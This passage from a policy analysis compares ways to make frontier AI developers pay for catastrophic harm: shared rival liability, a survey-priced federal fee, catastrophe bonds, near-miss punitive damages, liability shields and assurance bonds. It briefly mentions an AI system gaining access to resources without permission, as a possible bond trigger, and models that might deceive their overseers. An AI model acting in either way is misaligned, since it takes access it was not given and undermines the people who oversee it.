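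The earlier worked example shows how Friedman's rule could improve safety. The firm with $10 billion refuses a $200 million precaution against a $100 billion accident because the precaution saves it only $50 million a year. Under the rule, the firm's saving stays the same, but its rivals stand to lose the other $90 billion, so the precaution would save them a total of $450 million a year. They could pay for it themselves and still be $250 million better off, or they could press the firm to adopt it.

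This all depends on rivals knowing what the firm is doing. They have more technical knowledge than any insurer, but they are also the companies a developer most wants to keep its secrets from. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and share safety tools, and he would add an antitrust exemption if one were legally necessary. American nuclear operators built a strong system of peer review, but only after Three Mile Island, four years after Congress made them share the cost of one another's accidents. Shared liability may therefore support peer pressure but not be enough to start it.

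Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay. He is not sure this is always wise, because bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety research or send the developer's staff and models to a less careful company. The law could instead require rivals to pay once the developer has paid a fixed amount. If that amount were $5 billion, the firm in the example would save only $25 million by taking the precaution. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans, which would restore some of the incentive if the firm survived to repay them.

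The formula is a weaker part of the design. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is rather than how careful it is, so a developer could cut its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more thoroughly.

The rivals might also be unable to pay, since a catastrophe could frighten investors and customers away from all of them, just as one fall in prices bankrupted the self-bonded coal companies. Nuclear operators' retrospective premiums have a yearly limit to keep their owners solvent, but Friedman's outline has no such limit. Adding one would make bankruptcies less likely but would make victims wait years for their money.

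Friedman's scheme could supplement compulsory insurance, with rivals paying only for losses above the policy limit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), an ARI report on liability for AI agents, calls for more study of how to combine such approaches.

### A government fee set by a survey

In his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes making the government the insurer. Any developer training a model above a computing threshold would have to join a federal indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and survey respondents, including independent experts and the developers, would estimate how likely those disasters were.

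Developers know a lot about the danger but have a reason to understate it. To address this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. The organisers pay people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share of responses and the average predicted share. Prelec's full method also rewards accurate predictions.

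It works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the survey asks whether the risk from a type of model is high or low. Experts who think the risk is high expect 35 per cent of respondents to answer "high", while experts who think it is low expect 15 per cent to do so. An expert in the first group expects the average prediction to be about 22 per cent, because she thinks the other group will guess too low. She therefore expects "high" to be surprisingly common. The table shows the scores each group expects.

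| Expert's real opinion | Expected score for answering "high" | Expected score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | +0.46 | −0.18 |
| The risk is low | −0.18 | +0.04 |

Each expert expects to earn more by telling the truth, even though nobody can check the answer. But this holds only if they believe most other people are answering honestly.

A developer may still lie if a lower fee is worth more than the survey payment. Trout would either make the payments very large or ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Under the second method, a developer would have no reason to understate its own risk, but it might exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees, which would still depend on its answers.

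Respondents could also collude by all answering "low" while predicting that almost everyone else will say "high", which would make "low" look surprisingly common and raise its score. Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure most respondents had no stake in the result. He would also bar participants from surveying the experts beforehand, because the method relies on predictions that come from people's private knowledge. He cites studies that support the theory but says the method needs more testing.

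The serum cannot correct errors that honest experts share, or settle honest disagreements such as the one between forecasts of 0.12 and 20 per cent. To reward careful developers, the survey would also have to ask about each company separately, but most independent experts know little about what happens inside these companies.

Governments have seldom priced risk well in such programmes. When the US government indemnified nuclear operators, it charged each plant a fixed amount per unit of maximum power output. Trout notes that this gave operators little reason to take any precaution except building a smaller reactor. His survey would probably price risk better, and it would produce a charge for dangers that private insurers cannot cover.

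He would spend the revenue on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. The government would raise each project's total funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the total would rise to $16 million, but a single developer's $4 million would get no match. The formula gives more matching money to research that several developers value, though a company could exploit it by posing as several contributors.

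### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond passes the risk of a disaster to investors. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors put money into it as collateral. The entity keeps the money in safe assets while the developer pays the investors a regular coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the collateral pays for the losses. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

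This arrangement avoids the problem that made self-bonding fail, because the money is set aside before a disaster and does not depend on the developer's finances. But it is expensive. The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money each year and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking an uncertain risk. The coupon would therefore be 10 to 14 per cent of the collateral, compared with the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers quoted to Trout.

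The bonds would not provide much more cover than insurers, at least at first. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still be at most a quarter of the $20 billion judgment in Trout's test. Investors have far more money than insurers, but many would have reason to avoid AI bonds because the bonds would lose value when AI shares fell. The proposal suggests that investors could also bet against technology shares, but those who did so successfully would lose less in a catastrophe and so have less reason to examine the developer.

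The trigger is harder to design than the coupon. It could be a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, or total AI losses across the industry. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a trigger based on unauthorised access might have released hundreds of millions of dollars, although the attack did limited harm. A trigger based on a court award would not have released any money yet, since California did not sue until November. As a compromise, the proposal would move the money into escrow when a technical failure occurs and pay it out once a court has confirmed liability.

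Investors want a trigger that will rarely be met, because they lose money when it is. A narrow trigger also benefits the developer by lowering the coupon. Only the potential victims, who are not party to the contract, want a broad one. Letting each developer write its own trigger would not solve this, even if investors studied the terms carefully, so a regulator that made the bonds compulsory would have to define the trigger itself.

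The proposal adds a surcharge to reward safety, based on a Catastrophic Risk Index that would rate each developer's precautions much as credit agencies rate borrowers. Nobody has built the index, although evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already do some of the necessary testing. If developers paid for their own ratings, whoever produced the index would face the same conflict of interest that Weil sees in hired verifiers. Without a trustworthy index, investors could price the risk of the industry as a whole but would struggle to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

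### Damages for near misses

For catastrophes too large for anyone to insure, Weil proposes punitive damages instead. Courts would add them when an accident did limited harm but could easily have been a disaster, and the amount would reflect the disaster that was avoided. The developer would then pay for some of its catastrophic risk while it was still solvent and the courts were still working.

Suppose a careless practice has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 billion a year. It also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of harm. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened. If the developer's insurance covered such awards, its premium would then depend on the catastrophic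 risk as well.

Trout raises four objections. No court has used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would make rough and inconsistent estimates of the connection between accidents and catastrophic risk. And developers would get such an unclear signal that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers.

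The award in the example is 100 times the actual harm, which raises a serious constitutional problem because the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Awards would also vary enormously depending on the risk estimate used. If the higher of the two forecasts of existential catastrophe led to a $10 billion award, the lower one would lead to an award of about $60 million for the same accident.

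Near-miss damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. The FRONTIER Act would require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to. Even at the maximum, a developer would take 27 years to pay $10 billion in penalties. Near-miss damages would need much tougher reporting rules, but this is the only one of these designs that would charge developers after a real accident for the catastrophe it might have become.

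### Relying on existing law, or protecting developers from it

Some members of the Trump administration would rely on existing liability law. That law can influence the largest developers, which can now pay large damages, but it does not require companies to carry insurance. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply it to AI.

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for good conduct. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting the standards of an accredited private organisation. It failed, but Weil expects similar bills. OpenAI backed one in Illinois, SB 3444. Connecticut has adopted a milder version, a pilot programme that may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training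 data* describes a federal bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that offers protection to developers who disclose their training data and evaluation methods. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for their own work under the bill, so they could face more of the claims over AI errors at a time when insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies.

Economic theory gives some support to such protection. In the worked example, a firm with $20 billion adopts the precaution under a negligence rule, but under strict liability only a firm with $40 billion does. A legal shield that depended on the precaution would have the same effect as negligence. A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe may have a stronger incentive to take the precaution if doing so frees it from liability than if it is liable either way.

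This argument holds only if the standard includes the right precautions. Weil points out that a shield replaces an incentive to reduce risk by any worthwhile means with an incentive to do whatever earns the shield. A developer would gain nothing by fixing a danger that the standard had missed, and developers are the first to know about such dangers. Disclosure alone is an especially weak condition, because a company could meet it by accurately describing a dangerous model.

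A liability shield also leaves victims without compensation and gives AI developers less reason to buy insurance. The Price-Anderson Act capped liability but also provided money for victims, which a shield earned through certification or disclosure alone would not do.

### What the bills and model laws require

No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. State laws and bills mostly require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. Some state legislators have at least discussed insurance. *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024), from a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), includes a policy on liability insurance for AI.

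The European Parliament went further in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators would have been strictly liable, but only up to €2 million for deaths and injuries from any one operation of a system. Trout warns against this kind of broad, shallow mandate. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022 and abandoned the directive in 2025.

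The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or prove assets. Its strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), this limit is meant to match the functions the bill takes over. On that reading, a state could still require proof that a developer can pay. Developers might challenge a state law that also made them open their models to an insurer's inspection, because the bill reserves outside assessments of catastrophic risk for the federal government.

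The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states, would create the strict liability that Trout's mandate needs. It would apply when an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could collect the whole sum from any frontier developer that helped build the model, and that developer could seek contributions from the others. A developer that published its model's weights would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also cancel contracts that made customers cover the developer's liability.

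The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But the bill does not require insurance, a bond or proof of assets, so a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would have much the same incentives as before. The bill would also hold a parent company responsible only if the parent managed AI development from day to day. The Supreme Court's 1998 rule on polluting subsidiaries is similar, and both rules can let a parent avoid liability by leaving daily management to the subsidiary.

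The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) relies on approval. The main policies the Center lists are permits based on private audits, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers. The list does not include insurance or bonds.

### Whether a mandate would protect the largest developers

At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in little more than a day in the third quarter of 2026. Cohere, a much smaller developer, had annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2025, so the premium could have taken all of it.

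A mandate need not apply to companies of that size. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend $10 billion on AI over three years, and a $200 million yearly premium would add 6 per cent to that spending. The cost of computing already keeps most companies from developing frontier AI, and insurance would raise that barrier only slightly. But exempting small developers would exempt the companies least able to pay for the harm they cause. Trout suggests that if the mandate did cover them, the required amount could rise with the scale of their activity.

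Allowing captive insurers would favour large companies more than the premium would, because only large companies could avoid outside insurers' prices. The law could stop a mutual from shutting out new competitors by requiring it to accept any developer that met published conditions. A joint underwriting association would avoid this problem, because its members would not compete with the developers they insured.

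A mandate that strengthened the largest AI developers might not make anyone safer. There was evidence that larger oil producers in Texas were more careful than smaller ones, but there is no such evidence for AI developers.

### An assurance bond for AI

None of these proposals is an assurance bond, the refundable worst-case deposit that Costanza and Perrings designed. A $20 billion deposit would cost a developer about $1.6 billion a year if the money could earn 8 percentage points more elsewhere. This cost would give the developer a strong reason to produce evidence of safety, including evidence about dangers that no insurer would cover.

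The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could supply some of the evidence through their six-monthly reports. But a single favourable report might then release billions of dollars, so the developer could not be allowed to choose the verifier. The government would also have to say in advance which results would earn a refund. It could do this for precautions that an inspector can check, such as protecting a model from theft or containing it during tests. It would be much harder to say which results would show that a model would not deceive its overseers.

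Mining bonds work partly because the remaining danger shrinks as the land recovers. But a frontier AI developer keeps training more capable models, and each could bring a new worst case before the developer has recovered its deposit for the previous model.
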